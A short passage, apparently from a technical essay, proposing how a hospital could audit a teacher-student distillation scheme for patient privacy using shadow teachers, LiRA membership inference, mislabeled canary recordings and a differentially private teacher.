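The hospital could run a much stronger test on A3 before releasing anything. It would train, say, 64 teachers, each on a random half of the patients, and generate 20,000 stimuli from each. At the speed reported for digits, this would take about 43 hours on one graphics card. For every patient, the hospital could then use LiRA to compare the stimuli, and the students trained on them, from teachers that had that patient's data with those from teachers that didn't. It would report the success rate for the most exposed patients. Adding a few recordings with deliberately wrong labels to the training data would show how bad the worst case might be.

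The same test should include a teacher trained with patient-level differential privacy. Later computation can't weaken this guarantee, so it would also cover the stimuli and every student, provided that the thresholds, the signal range and any identity network don't reveal the data in another way. The 2019 paper named differential privacy as a next step, but the longer study applied it only to the competing generators. A private teacher would probably be less accurate, and it is unknown how much accuracy the students would lose as a result.
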